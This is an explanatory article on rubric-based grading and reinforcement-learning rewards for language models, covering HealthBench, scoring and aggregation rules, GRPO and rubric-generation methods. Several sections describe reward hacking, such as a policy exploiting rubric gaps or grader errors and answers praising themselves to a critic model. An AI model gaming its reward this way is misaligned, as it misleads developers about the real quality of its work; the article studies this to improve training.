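# Rubric-Based Grading and Rewards for Open-Ended Model Outputs, and the Adversarial Probing of Rubrics

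## What a rubric is and why open-ended answers are graded with one

A rubric is a list of criteria, usually weighted, that a person or a program uses to score an answer. The term comes from education. *The Rules of the Game* (2026), a survey of rubrics for language models, describes the classroom version as a scoring guide that lists which aspects of an answer to assess and what stronger and weaker work looks like on each. Developers of large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, adopted rubrics to grade responses to questions that have no single right answer. Since 2025 they have also trained models on the resulting scores, and this training causes most of the problems with rubrics.

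A program can check a maths answer against the known solution and check computer code by running tests. Such checks suit reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model produces many answers, receives a number (the reward) for each, and becomes more likely to produce the kind that received higher rewards. Researchers call this combination reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, or RLVR. Nobody can write an answer key for open-ended tasks such as replying to a worried patient, summarising a long report or writing an essay. Two good replies may have hardly a sentence in common, and one dangerous line may make an otherwise correct reply bad.

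### A small example

Suppose a user writes: "My father is 71 and takes warfarin. His knee has hurt since yesterday. Can I give him ibuprofen?" Warfarin is a blood thinner. An invented rubric for this prompt might have four criteria:

1. The answer advises against ibuprofen because, taken with warfarin, it raises the risk of bleeding (5 points).
2. The answer does not tell the father to stop taking warfarin (4 points).
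3. The answer names a safer painkiller, such as paracetamol at a normal dose (3 points).
4. The answer recommends checking with a pharmacist or doctor (2 points).

Each criterion is a statement that a reader can judge true or false of an answer without judging the whole answer. Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, call these yes-or-no criteria atomic. In their scheme, an analytic rubric separately scores several dimensions, such as clarity or accuracy, often on a scale. They consider a holistic rubric, which gives one overall judgment, a forerunner of the other types and hardly a rubric at all.

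The rubric generator is the language model that writes the criteria. It often works from a reference answer, a good answer to the same prompt written by an expert or a stronger language model. The grader, which papers also call the "verifier" or "judge", is the language model that decides whether an answer meets each criterion. In training, the answers come from the policy, the model being trained. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used different models for these roles. OpenAI's o3-mini and GPT-4o wrote 7 to 20 criteria for each prompt from a reference answer, the smaller GPT-4o-mini graded the answers, and the policy was Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model.

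Writing criteria and applying them are separate jobs, even when one model does both, and each can fail on its own. A grader error occurs when the grader misapplies a correct criterion, for example by awarding the five points to an answer to the warfarin question that calls a short course of ibuprofen fine. A better grader can't fix a rubric gap, where the rubric lacks a criterion it needs. Suppose the knee in the warfarin question is also swollen. In someone on warfarin, a painful swollen joint can mean bleeding into the joint, which needs prompt attention. None of the four criteria covers this, so an answer can earn all fourteen points without asking about swelling.

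### What a judge, a reward model and a rubric each hide

The simplest way to score an open-ended answer is to ask a language model for an overall score, say from 1 to 10, a method called LLM-as-a-judge. It takes one request per answer and no preparation, but the score doesn't show what standard the judge applied. If the warfarin answer gets a 7, the developer cannot tell whether it lost three points for a missing warning or for a brusque tone, and the judge may weigh the two differently on the next run. *The Rules of the Game* attributes the inconsistency of such judges to prompts that don't state the evaluation criteria.

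The older method uses a preference reward model. Annotators compare pairs of answers, and developers train a separate model to predict which answer people will prefer. That model then supplies the reward, a procedure known as reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). The method is expensive because it requires many comparisons. The grading standard is contained in the reward model's parameters, so nobody can read it or change a single criterion. Gunjal and colleagues cite earlier findings that these models overfit to superficial features, such as length and formatting, and to the biases of particular annotators.

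A rubric lets the developer see which criterion an answer failed and then delete, reword or reweight that criterion. It also requires more writing and more grading. *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026), a study of the medical summaries that Google's search engine generates, graded 3,474 summaries against a total of 41,180 criteria and sent each criterion to the grader as a separate request. The computing cost can still be small. In a modest training run that *Autorubric* (2026) describes, grading cost about 12 dollars for 50 training steps, with an average of 7.4 criteria per prompt. That figure excludes the time of the experts who curated the criteria.

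*DR Tulu* (2025), which describes training a model to write researched answers with citations, makes the usual claim that rubrics are worth the extra effort because concrete criteria leave less room for a judge's biases and give more consistent scores from run to run. Gunjal and colleagues offer some support: judge models of every size they tried picked the better of two medical answers more often with a rubric.

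A grader that sticks to a rubric misses whatever the rubric's author left out. With only the four criteria, it can't mark down the warfarin answer for ignoring the swollen knee. A judge giving an overall score might do so, even if nobody could tell afterwards why the answer lost points. The methods can also be combined. A rubric specifies the standard for grading, so a judge can apply it, and developers can use rubrics to train a reward model.

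### From checklists to physicians' criteria

At first, researchers used written criteria mainly to evaluate models. Chen and colleagues describe the years up to 2023 as a shift from holistic judgments to explicit criteria. MT-Bench, a 2023 test, had a judge model score whole answers, while G-Eval had one score separate dimensions of quality. In 2024, TICK divided the evaluation further into atomic checks, using a checklist derived from the instruction given to the model.

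Written standards had by then also entered training through Constitutional AI, which Anthropic published in 2022. It uses a fixed set of natural-language principles to guide a model's feedback on answers, and that feedback then trains the policy. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (Shan and Shao, 2026) treats such a constitution and a rubric as the same kind of object at different levels of detail. A constitution states what matters before anyone has seen the prompt, so a principle such as harmlessness covers every conversation but cannot mention warfarin. A prompt-specific rubric can include such details. Shan and Shao also cite Rule Based Rewards, a 2024 method that turned natural-language rules directly into rewards for safe behaviour.

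HealthBench, a benchmark OpenAI released in May 2025, made rubrics for individual prompts prominent. OpenAI worked on it with 262 physicians practising across 60 countries, according to HTN's *OpenAI introduces HealthBench benchmark for evaluating capabilities of health AI systems* (2025). Each of the 5,000 conversations has its own rubric, created by physicians. The rubrics contain 48,562 unique criteria across seven themes, including emergency referrals and global health, according to National Law Review's *HealthBench*. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 model grades the responses.

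To check the grader, GPT-4.1, OpenAI compared its verdicts with 60,896 verdicts from 186 of the physicians on 29,511 cases, where a case is one answer paired with one criterion. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports a macro-F1 of 0.709. F1 is a measure of accuracy that penalises both false alarms and misses, and macro-F1 is the average of the F1 for "met" verdicts and the F1 for "not met" verdicts, weighted equally. The equal weighting matters because 77% of the physicians' verdicts were "met", so a grader that always answered "met" would match 77% of verdicts but have a macro-F1 of only about 0.435.

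A score of 0.709 is well above what chance would produce and well short of perfect agreement, which would be 1. Physicians did not do obviously better, since agreement between two physicians ranged from 55% to 75%, and agreement between the model and a physician fell in the same range. Physicians who graded the same answer on the same criterion disagreed in 22.5% of cases.

Borgohain and Mariathas examined why physicians disagreed in their grading. Differences in individual severity mattered little, as the physician doing the grading accounted for only 2.4% of the variance in verdicts. The criterion accounted for 15.8% of that variance, but for only 3.6% to 6.9% of the variance in whether physicians disagreed. Most of the disagreement was specific to the particular case, and physicians disagreed more about borderline answers than about clearly good or bad ones. Missing context or ambiguous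 phrasing in the conversation more than doubled the odds of disagreement, whereas real medical uncertainty had no measurable effect. Even missing context explained only about 3% of the variance. Better wording of criteria would therefore help somewhat, but would probably leave most of the disagreement in place.

The 0.709 agreement figure is also limited because the physicians judged only 34 "consensus" criteria that many conversations share, not the criteria that physicians wrote for a single conversation. Conversation-specific criteria made up 85% of the total in the rubrics that *Does the Citation Matter?* took from HealthBench. GPT-4.1 may grade those just as well, or better, since they tend to be more concrete, but the 0.709 does not measure this.

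### Rubrics in the training of released models

In July 2025, Gunjal and colleagues at the data company Scale AI used prompt-specific rubrics as the reward for training models. They tested the models on HealthBench and, in some runs, also took training prompts from it.

In the same month, the Chinese laboratory Moonshot AI disclosed that it had trained a released model, Kimi K2, partly on rubrics. The *Kimi K2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a "self-critique rubric reward" for tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing. Kimi K2 writes several answers to a prompt, then acts as its own critic and ranks them by comparing pairs against a set of rubrics, rather than by adding up points. The critic may weigh most criteria against its own prior judgment. To keep the critic from drifting, Moonshot keeps training it during reinforcement learning with answers to tasks that do have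 checkable solutions.

Moonshot's rubrics come in three groups. The appendix prints the three "core" rubrics, which cover clarity, conversational engagement and an objective tone, and two "prescriptive" rules introduced to eliminate reward hacking: an answer must not open by complimenting the user or the question, and it must not explain why it is a good answer. The second rule looks like a response to answers that had won points by praising themselves to the critic, though Moonshot does not describe what it had observed. The appendix omits the remaining rubrics, which Moonshot's staff wrote for specific kinds of instruction. Moonshot claims improvement in areas such as creative writing and complex reasoning but gives no figure for how much the rubrics contributed.

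Moonshot acknowledges that its rubrics may favour answers that sound confident, even where the subject is uncertain, because they reward a single clear recommendation and penalise hedging such as "I might be wrong". Moonshot attributes this penalty to its prescriptive rules, but neither of the two rules printed in the report mentions hedging. Either the printed list is incomplete or the critic applies the ban on self-assessment more widely than its wording suggests.

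*DR Tulu* reports a more conventional use of rubrics. Its model searches for sources and writes a long answer with citations, and a judge scores the final text against weighted criteria specific to each training question. Kili Technology, a data-labelling company with a commercial interest in the matter, gives a second-hand account of DeepSeek V4. It writes that DeepSeek replaced scalar reward models with a generative one for tasks that are hard to verify, and that this still required rubric-guided data.

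### Reward hacking

Moonshot's two prescriptive rules address the general problem of reward hacking, in which a policy's measured reward rises without the improvement in quality that the reward was meant to track. Ordinary training can produce reward hacking without the policy intending to cheat.

A rubric with gaps can measure models quite well and still fail as a training target. Suppose the warfarin rubric is used to grade answers from twenty models that were not trained on it. Models with sound medical knowledge will tend to mention the bleeding risk, and many of them will also ask about swelling, so scores on the four criteria also reflect much that the criteria leave out. Training weakens that link. The policy writes a batch of answers, the rubric scores them on the four criteria alone, and the update makes whatever distinguished the high scorers more common, whether or not it would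 help the patient. A ten-word line about asking a pharmacist earns two points, while a question about swelling earns none. After many updates, the score may no longer predict quality as it used to, because the correlation held for the earlier answers and the policy now writes different ones. Training can also amplify grader errors. An error triggered by a phrase in one of a thousand answers hardly changes a benchmark average, but a policy that happens on the phrase will use it repeatedly to gain points. *RARE* (2026), a paper on rubrics that change during training, lists incomplete criteria as an opening for reward hacking, and Shan and Shao compare exploiting a rubric to overfitting, because the policy fits one brittle estimate of what makes an answer good. The training score cannot reveal the problem, because it rises even when the policy gains points without improving its answers.

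## How criteria are combined into a score and a training reward

The grader marks each criterion "met" or "not met" for an answer, but the usual training algorithm needs one number per answer. How a developer combines these verdicts into that number affects what the policy learns, even when the criteria and the grader stay the same.

### Scoring four answers

The warfarin rubric can serve again, with one criterion turned into a fault: an answer loses 4 points if it tells the father to stop taking warfarin. The ibuprofen warning still earns 5 points, a safer painkiller 3 and a referral to a pharmacist or doctor 2. A training step begins with the policy writing several answers to the same prompt. Suppose it writes four:

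- A advises against ibuprofen and recommends asking a pharmacist, but names no other painkiller.
- B gives the same advice as A and also tells the father to stop taking warfarin.
- C meets all three positive criteria and avoids the fault.
- D suggests paracetamol and stops there.

The most common scoring rule adds up the weights of all the criteria that hold for the answer, including the negative ones, and divides by the total positive weight:

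signed score = (sum of weights of criteria that hold) ÷ (sum of positive weights)

*Co-Evolving Policy and Rubric via Capability Awareness for Open-Ended Generation* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) and *Breaking the Exploration Bottleneck* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) both use this rule. *Beyond Single-shot Writing* (2026), which applies it to research reports, explains that the denominator leaves out the negative weights because a perfect answer earns every positive point and loses none, so the positive weights add up to the maximum score. A very bad answer can score below zero. For example, one that contained only the advice to stop taking warfarin would score −0.4.

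Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, instead give points for each fault the answer avoids:

avoidance score = (weights of positive criteria met + sizes of penalties avoided) ÷ (sum of all weights, ignoring signs)

The denominator is now 14 and the score always lies between 0 and 1. This is equivalent to the rubric's original wording, in which an answer earned 4 of 14 points for not telling the father to stop taking warfarin.

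| Answer | Positive points | Fault | Signed score | Avoidance score | Advantage under either rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 + 2 | no | 0.70 | 0.79 | +0.42 |
| B | 5 + 2 | yes | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.93 |
| C | 5 + 3 + 2 | no | 1.00 | 1.00 | +1.44 |
| D | 3 | no | 0.30 | 0.50 | −0.93 |

B and D score much higher under the avoidance rule, but the last column, which training uses, doesn't change. For this rubric, the avoidance score always equals (10 × signed score + 4) ÷ 14, so one rule is a linear rescaling of the other. *MetaRubric* (2026) subtracts a fixed offset (4 in this example) from the total weight of fulfilled requirements and divides the result by a fixed number (here 10), which shows how the two rules are linked.

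### Group relative policy optimization

Developers usually update the policy with group relative policy optimization (GRPO), which dates from 2024 work on mathematical reasoning. GRPO compares each answer with the other answers to the same prompt, and expresses the result as an advantage:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) ÷ (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Under the signed rule, the four rewards have a mean of 0.575 and a standard deviation of about 0.295, so C's advantage is 0.425 ÷ 0.295, or +1.44. The two scoring rules give identical advantages because adding a constant to every reward shifts the mean by the same amount, and multiplying every reward by a positive constant scales the standard deviation and each reward's distance from the mean equally. A criterion that all four answers meet also has no effect on the advantages, so the policy learns nothing from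 it. Proximal policy optimization, an older algorithm, needs a second model to estimate the expected reward. Zhou and colleagues note that GRPO doesn't need this model, because it compares each reward with the group's mean.

The advantage then has to change the policy's parameters. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and gives each possible next token a probability. For every token in the four answers, GRPO divides the probability under the policy being updated by the probability under a frozen copy, the one that wrote the answers. This ratio starts at 1. The update raises the following quantity, averaged over tokens and answers:

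the smaller of (ratio × advantage) and (clipped ratio × advantage)

The clipped ratio is the same ratio limited to the range from 1 − ε to 1 + ε. If ε is 0.2, making a token in C more likely improves the objective only until the token is 20% more likely than before. For a token in B, whose advantage is negative, making it less likely improves the objective only until it is 20% less likely. This limit keeps the policy from changing sharply because of a few answers. It applies only to changes in the direction the advantage favors, so if a token in C has become less likely, the objective still favors raising its probability. After the update, the policy writes new answers and the cycle repeats.

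Implementations differ in details that affect what the policy learns. Zhang and colleagues average over the tokens within each answer first, so a long answer counts no more than a short one. *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025) averages over all the tokens in the group, which gives long answers more influence. It also omits the KL penalty, a common term that discourages the policy from moving far from its starting point.

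The two scoring rules are no longer interchangeable if a developer drops the division by the standard deviation. For this prompt, advantages under the avoidance rule would then be 10/14 of their size under the signed rule, and the ratio would be smaller for rubrics with heavier penalties. Ye and colleagues set negative scores to zero. Under that rule, an answer that only tells the father to stop taking warfarin rises from −0.4 to 0 and ties with an answer that earns nothing and does no harm. The avoidance rule would still separate the two, with scores of 0 and 0.29.

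### When different failures get the same reward

B and D have the same advantage, −0.93, although they fail in different ways. B gives the most important advice but then makes a dangerous recommendation, while D avoids that recommendation but never warns about ibuprofen. *BalCapRL* (2026), a paper on training models to caption images, proves more generally that when developers add rewards before normalising within the group, many different combinations of rewards produce the same advantage.

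The advantage also applies to every token in the answer, so the update makes B's correct warning about bleeding less likely along with its bad advice about warfarin. In this group the damage is limited because A and C contain the same warning, and their updates raise its probability.

*GDPO* (2026) proposes normalising each reward separately across the group before adding them. With the rubric's weights and a final normalisation across the group, this gives the four answers about +0.50, −0.88, +1.39 and −1.02. B and D now differ because D alone misses two criteria that the other three answers meet, and separate normalisation magnifies rare failures. The difference does not reflect a judgement that D's failure is worse. *Rubrics Beyond Evaluation* (2026) also computes advantages separately for each criterion, but uses only criteria whose measured reliability is at least 0.8 and on which the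 answers differ enough.

Some methods make certain failures impossible to offset. In *V-Rubrics* (2026), which trains models to answer faithfully about images, a confirmed fault cancels the credit for everything else. B would then score 0 and become the worst of the four, with an advantage of −1.31 compared with −0.53 for D. *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards* (2026) sets the reward to zero if an answer fails any essential criterion, or only partly meets two or more of them. If the ibuprofen warning counts as essential, D scores 0 and the advantages of B and D swap. The developer who chooses the veto therefore decides which mistake is worse. If every answer in a group triggers the veto, all the rewards and advantages are zero, and the policy has nothing to learn from that group.

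### Letting the grader weigh the criteria

Gunjal and colleagues call the weighted sum explicit aggregation. In their alternative, implicit aggregation, the grader sees the whole rubric with its importance labels and gives a single rating from 1 to 10, which they rescale to between 0 and 1. Nobody has to choose numerical weights, and the grader can give B a low rating for its warfarin advice alone, but the rating doesn't show which criteria the answer met.

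*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) compares ways of combining the same criteria. It trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, on medical rubrics and scores its answers on HealthBench's consensus criteria, which were not used in training. The untrained model scored 54.1. Training with a weighted sum lowered the score to 26.0, while implicit aggregation lowered it to 36.7. Grouping the criteria without rewording them, and giving a group points only when the answer met every criterion in it, resulted in a score of 34.9.

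The paper's explanation is that a sum lets easy points make up for a missed critical one. A reminder to drink water can earn as many points as a correct decision about emergency care, and is far easier for the policy to produce. The result is strong evidence that aggregation matters in medicine, although every version still ended well below the untrained model, and the scoring was done by a language model rather than physicians. In science, implicit aggregation and word-for-word grouping each recovered at most 3.2 points, while the paper's own method, which rewrites each group as a single description with a condition that voids it, recovered 7.5. The science criteria require substantive steps such as derivations, and a judge may struggle to check many of those at once.

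*How Reward Gain Imbalance Shapes Ranking* (2026) points out that equal weights don't guarantee equal influence. A grader that returns scores between 0 and 1 might give 0.9 for meeting one criterion and 0.1 for missing it, but 0.6 and 0.4 for another. Meeting the first criterion then raises the reward four times as much as meeting the second.

### One grading request or many

A grader can also read the whole rubric in one request and return a separate verdict on each criterion. This takes fewer requests, but the verdicts may influence one another. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one request per criterion for its main runs to avoid halo effects, in which a good impression on one point affects the judgment of others. In *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026), when judges scored four or six criteria in one prompt, the order of the criteria had a statistically significant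 effect on the scores in 58 of 60 tests.

There are also theoretical arguments for giving each criterion a separate verdict. *Rubric-Grounded RL* (2026) argues that if the grader's mistakes on different criteria are independent, some of them cancel in the sum, but systematic mistakes do not. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (2026) models a judge that compares two answers and gives one overall verdict. With K equally weighted criteria, the information this verdict gives about each criterion shrinks roughly with the square of K, so with ten criteria it is about a hundredth of what it would be with one. This estimate comes from an informal analysis, not a measurement.

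These arguments don't contradict the better medical results from implicit aggregation, because they concern a different problem. Separate verdicts may well describe an answer more accurately, but even when they are accurate, a weighted sum can let several minor points offset a missed emergency.

Computing time often determines whether criteria are graded one at a time or all at once. Ye and colleagues used 32 prompts per step, four answers per prompt and about 11 criteria per answer, or roughly 1,400 verdicts before each update. Grading took 70 to 80% of each step's time, even with as many processors for grading as for training. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) takes a middle course and sends the grader up to four criteria at a time.

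### Rubrics as Rewards

Gunjal and colleagues, whose experiments remain the standard reference for training on rubrics, built one dataset of 20,166 medical questions and another of 20,625 science questions, with an average of 7.5 criteria per question. Each criterion has one of four labels, which explicit aggregation converts to weights: Essential (1.0), Important (0.7), Optional (0.3) and Pitfall (0.9). According to the instructions given to the rubric generator, an answer that misses an essential criterion is invalid, but two important criteria together outweigh one essential criterion.

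Gunjal and colleagues are also unclear about whether meeting a pitfall criterion earns or loses credit. They state that they phrase pitfalls positively, as in "avoids misinformation", so that avoiding a fault earns credit. But their printed instructions have the generator begin each pitfall with "Does not mention" or "Recommends", and one example is meant to penalise an answer that "does not mention" the risks of overcorrecting a patient's blood acidity. With a weight of +0.9 and a grader that read it literally, that criterion would reward the omission. They may have reworded the pitfalls before training. A grader that weighs the whole list itself would probably apply the criterion as intended either way, which might account for some of the advantage they found for implicit aggregation.

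The policy generated 16 answers per question, and training ran for 300 steps. The comparison models were trained in the same way but with other rewards. In Direct-Likert, the grader rated each answer from 1 to 10 without a rubric, and in Reference-Likert, it rated each answer against a reference answer. A third comparison applied the same four generic criteria, such as being concise and factually correct, to every question, and did worse than rubrics written for each question.

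Compared with Direct-Likert, the weaker of the two rating baselines, implicit aggregation improved scores by up to 31% on HealthBench and 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a multiple-choice test of difficult science questions. These gains are relative, so a 7% gain on a score of 35% would be about 2.5 percentage points. The gains over Reference-Likert were small but consistent.

Gunjal and colleagues also report absolute scores from an experiment that used about 3,500 HealthBench prompts for training and 1,000 others for testing. The trained model scored 23.9% when the reward was a rating made without a rubric or reference answer, 31.7% when it was a rating against a reference answer, and 35.9% when it came from implicit aggregation with rubrics that a model had written from reference answers. In relative terms, the last score is 50% higher than the first but only 13% higher than the second. Rubrics written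 without a reference answer led to a score of 32.0%, which is 0.3 points above rating against a reference answer, a difference that Gunjal and colleagues nevertheless call significant.

GPT-4o-mini graded both the training answers and the HealthBench test answers in the main comparison, so a policy that had learned to exploit that grader's errors would also score higher on the test. The gain was smaller on GPQA-Diamond, which is better evidence here because it has fixed correct answers.

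The experiments give little support for tuning the criterion weights finely. A policy trained on the full rubrics scored 37.2% on the 1,000 test prompts. Removing the importance labels raised the score to 38.8%, removing the pitfalls left it unchanged, and keeping only the essential criteria lowered it to 34.9%. The paper gives no error margins for these scores, so the gain from removing the labels may be noise.

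### When the policy grades itself

Ye and colleagues had the current policy grade its own answers, one criterion at a time, instead of using a separate grader. They trained Qwen3-32B, an open model, on 4,000 HealthBench prompts and tested it on HealthBench Hard, a set of 1,000 difficult ones. With GPT-4.1 grading the test, its score rose from 0.147 to 0.500 after training. Training with a fixed copy of Qwen3-32B as the grader gave 0.446, and self-grading with a less random sampling setting gave 0.486. OpenAI's GPT-5 scored 0.462, but the comparison favors Qwen3-32B, which had trained on thousands of prompts from the same benchmark with the same kind of physician-written rubrics.

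A policy that grades itself might become lenient. Uniform leniency would do little harm, because it raises every reward in the group and GRPO subtracts the mean, but leniency towards particular phrases would invite reward hacking. Ye and colleagues found that the grader's agreement with physicians' verdicts did not fall during training. Using GPT-4.1 for the final test also guards against errors specific to Qwen. Neither check can show whether the rubrics omit something important.

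Self-grading also used less compute, needing 32 processors instead of 64 and cutting the time per step by 25 to 35%. Qwen3-8B, a weaker model, benefited from 1,000 extra verdicts by GPT-4.1, but its training collapsed into repetitive text after about 600 steps. The larger model remained stable and did worse with the extra verdicts.

All of these results come from one medical benchmark. The answers grew until they reached the length limit, becoming more complete but less concise and harder to read. Scores from different graders are also not comparable. On HealthBench Hard, the same untrained model scored 0.288 when graded by Qwen3-32B, 0.250 by Kimi K2 and 0.147 by GPT-4.1. A developer relying on Qwen3-32B would therefore have seen a score nearly twice as high as one relying on GPT-4.1.

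## How language models write rubrics

Physicians wrote the criteria in HealthBench, but experts are too expensive to write a rubric for each of tens of thousands of training prompts, so developers usually use a language model instead. *The Rules of the Game* sorts these methods partly by the model's input, which ranges from the prompt alone to pairs of answers with the better one labeled.

A poor rubric can be worse than none. *C2* (2026) tested this on 300 questions for which the same model had written both a highly rated and a poorly rated rubric. Without a rubric, the open model Qwen3 picked the better of two answers 61.0% of the time. The highly rated rubrics raised this to 74.7%, while the poorly rated ones lowered it to 49.3%, about the same as guessing.

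### From the prompt alone

The simplest method is to send the generator a prompt with general advice on writing rubrics and ask for a list of criteria. This takes one request per prompt and works best when the prompt states its requirements exactly. *OpenRubrics* (Liu, Xu et al., 2025) gives the example of a request to describe a character in fewer than two paragraphs. Two judge models without a rubric chose an answer that broke the limit because it seemed more vivid or detailed. A rubric written from the prompt listed the limit as a criterion, and the judge that used it chose the other answer.

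Most requests don't state everything that matters in a response. The model writing the rubric has one attempt to supply the missing criteria, and nothing in the method detects an omission. *The Rules of the Game* adds that some of the resulting criteria are too vague ("the response should be helpful"), others are too specific, and many are correct but fail to separate good answers from bad ones. In *AdaRubric* (2026), five experts rated model-generated rubrics for 60 tasks in which an AI agent uses websites and tools. They gave these rubrics 4.1 out of 5 for completeness, compared with 4.5 for expert-designed rubrics. The generated rubrics mostly fell short on edge cases, such as what the agent should do when a website shows a CAPTCHA.

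### With a reference answer

A reference answer supplies facts that the model writing the rubric may lack or otherwise leave out. The policy that Gunjal and colleagues trained scored higher with rubrics written from a reference answer than with rubrics written without one. This approach requires one good answer per prompt, from an expert or a stronger model.

A rubric generated from a reference answer tends to omit what the reference omits. If the reference answer to the warfarin question never mentions swelling, the generator is unlikely to add a criterion for it. The generator may also turn incidental details into requirements, so that an answer loses points for recommending a different but equally safe treatment. A single good answer also doesn't show how bad answers go wrong, so the generator can't use it to determine which criteria a bad answer would fail.

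### A better and a worse answer

In contrastive generation, the model receives two or more answers ranked by preference and explains why the higher-ranked ones are better. Liu and colleagues used this method to build OpenRubrics, a collection of rubrics covering 35,700 prompts. GPT-4.1-mini wrote each rubric as a set of hard rules, which restate the prompt's explicit requirements, and principles, which describe the qualities that distinguish the preferred answer.

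One prompt asks for the negative form of "I was delighted to hear from you." The preferred answer is "I was not delighted to hear from you" and the rejected one is "I did not hear from you." Both are negative, so both satisfy the hard rule. Comparing them led to two principles: the answer should keep the original meaning apart from the negation, and it should keep the sentence's structure.

Liu and colleagues then had Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite judge the answers using the rubric, and kept the rubric only if the judge's choices agreed with the known preferences. *The Rules of the Game* describes this as a check on held-out pairs, but the equations in *OpenRubrics* apply it to the same answers that the generator saw. The check therefore removes rubrics that don't lead the judge to the known preference on their own example, but can't detect rubrics that work only on that example. *Auto-Rubric as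 Reward* (2026), a method for image generation, tries to avoid such narrow rubrics by merging rubrics from many pairs into one general rubric.

Contrastive generation requires several answers and a preference label for each prompt, and the labels may be wrong. For the science and medical prompts in OpenRubrics, two automated reward models picked the best and worst answers, so the rubrics may reproduce those models' biases. The difference between two answers may also not be what matters most. If both answers to the warfarin question warn about bleeding and only one names paracetamol, the comparison suggests a criterion about paracetamol but not one about bleeding.

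### Several strong answers

*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) starts with a rubric written from the prompt alone and refines it in rounds. In each round, a grader scores a pool of strong answers with the current rubric. GPT-4.1 then adds, splits, rewords or deletes criteria so that the rubric distinguishes between the two highest-scoring answers. The pool comes from stronger models because the policy rarely writes excellent answers before training.

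The paper's worked example concerns a girl with cavernous sinus thrombosis, a dangerous blood clot behind the eyes. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro both give the right diagnosis, call it an emergency and explain the symptoms, so each scores 18 out of 20 on the initial rubric. Only one says the girl needs urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis. GPT-4.1 adds a criterion for imaging, among other changes, and the scores become 25 and 22 out of 27.

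This method takes the most compute of the four. In its largest version, 16 models each answered 5,000 prompts, producing 80,000 answers per dataset before any grading. It also relies heavily on GPT-4.1's judgment, because GPT-4.1 isn't told which of the two answers is better. If it mistakes a harmless difference for an improvement, the new criterion will reward that difference. And because the pair is chosen using the current rubric, an excellent answer that the rubric scores too low may never be compared.

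### Why errors among the best answers matter most

Zhang and colleagues focus on the best answers because of how strong optimisation changes what a policy writes. In the usual objective, training maximises the expected reward minus β times the KL penalty for moving away from the original model. A smaller β means stronger optimisation. The policy that solves this problem exactly reweights the original model's answers:

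new probability of an answer ∝ old probability × e^(reward ÷ β)

Suppose the rewards of the original model's answers are spread evenly between 0 and 1. With β = 1, the top tenth of answers by reward makes up 15% of what the trained policy writes. With β = 0.1, that tenth makes up 63% and the lower half less than 1%, so reward errors in the lower half hardly matter, but errors in the top tenth affect most of the policy's output.

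The theory compares different kinds of grading error by supposing that the rubric shuffles the true quality scores. If the rubric reverses the order of the best answers, the policy's win rate against the original model looks acceptable after a little training but falls as training moves the policy further from that model. If the rubric ranks only the best 10% of answers correctly and misgrades the rest, the win rate still approaches the optimum.

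Larger reversals do more damage. If the rubric reverses the order of the top tenth of answers, its highest reward goes to an answer at the 90th percentile of true quality, so the win rate ends at about 90% even with unlimited optimisation. If it reverses the top half, the win rate ends at 50%, no better than the original model. The theory explains why errors at the top matter more than errors at the bottom, but it predicts a collapse only when the errors are large.

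The result also depends on simplifying assumptions. Training must reach the exact optimum, and true quality must be spread evenly over the original model's answers. The reward must have the same even spread, which rules out ties like the one in the thrombosis example, where both answers scored 18. The reward must also depend on true quality alone, so two equally good answers always receive the same reward. That excludes a common kind of reward hacking, in which a phrase misleads the grader into scoring one bad answer far above others that are just as bad.

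### What the experiments found

Zhang and colleagues tested the idea by training Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 5,000 medical prompts, using different rubrics in each run. Some rubrics came from the prompt alone. The team refined others using one pair of answers from either Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, their "good" model, or Gemini 2.5 Pro, their "great" one. The rest went through four rounds of refinement, using answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro alone or from the 16 models. GPT-4.1 then compared each trained model's answers to 1,000 held-out prompts with those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

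The policy trained on prompt-only rubrics won 21.7% of these comparisons, less than the 25.8% for supervised fine-tuning without a rubric reward. Four rounds of refinement with the diverse pool raised the win rate to 34.4%, and the HealthBench score rose from 0.300 to 0.351. Win rates on two sets of general prompts also rose, from 31.3% to 39.7% and from 29.7% to 35.1%.

In longer medical runs, the most refined rubrics delayed over-optimisation but did not prevent it. Training rewards rose similarly with every set of rubrics, but with the initial rubrics, or those refined with a single pair, the win rate peaked early and fell sharply after about 60 steps. With the most refined rubrics, the decline began after about 160 steps.

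Part of the improvement could reflect GPT-4.1's preferences, because it both refined the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. Zhang and colleagues used one model for both tasks so that disagreement between two models would not obscure the comparison. The HealthBench gain is better evidence, because physicians wrote the HealthBench criteria.

Zhang and colleagues also trained conventional reward models on GPT-4.1's preferences between pairs of answers. A reward model trained on Gemini 2.5 Pro's answers led to a win rate of 22.4%, compared with 26.8% for one trained on answers from the original policy. Using both kinds of answers raised the win rate to 30.7% but left the HealthBench score at 0.303. They suspect that the reward model learned superficial features of Gemini's writing. A rubric is less prone to this problem because it gives points only for the qualities it lists.

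### What makes a criterion usable

A relevant criterion is of little use if the grader can't apply it reliably. Zhang and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 several requirements, three of which matter for almost any rubric. The first two examples below are adapted from their instructions, and the third comes from their thrombosis rubric.

| Requirement | Weak criterion | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| It checks one thing | Names George Washington as the first US president and says he served two terms | Write a separate criterion for each fact |
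| It contains the facts needed to judge it | Mentions the capital of Canada | Mentions that the capital of Canada is Ottawa |
| It does not repeat another criterion | Avoids a wrong main diagnosis, in a rubric that already asks for the right one | Delete it and keep the criterion that names the diagnosis |

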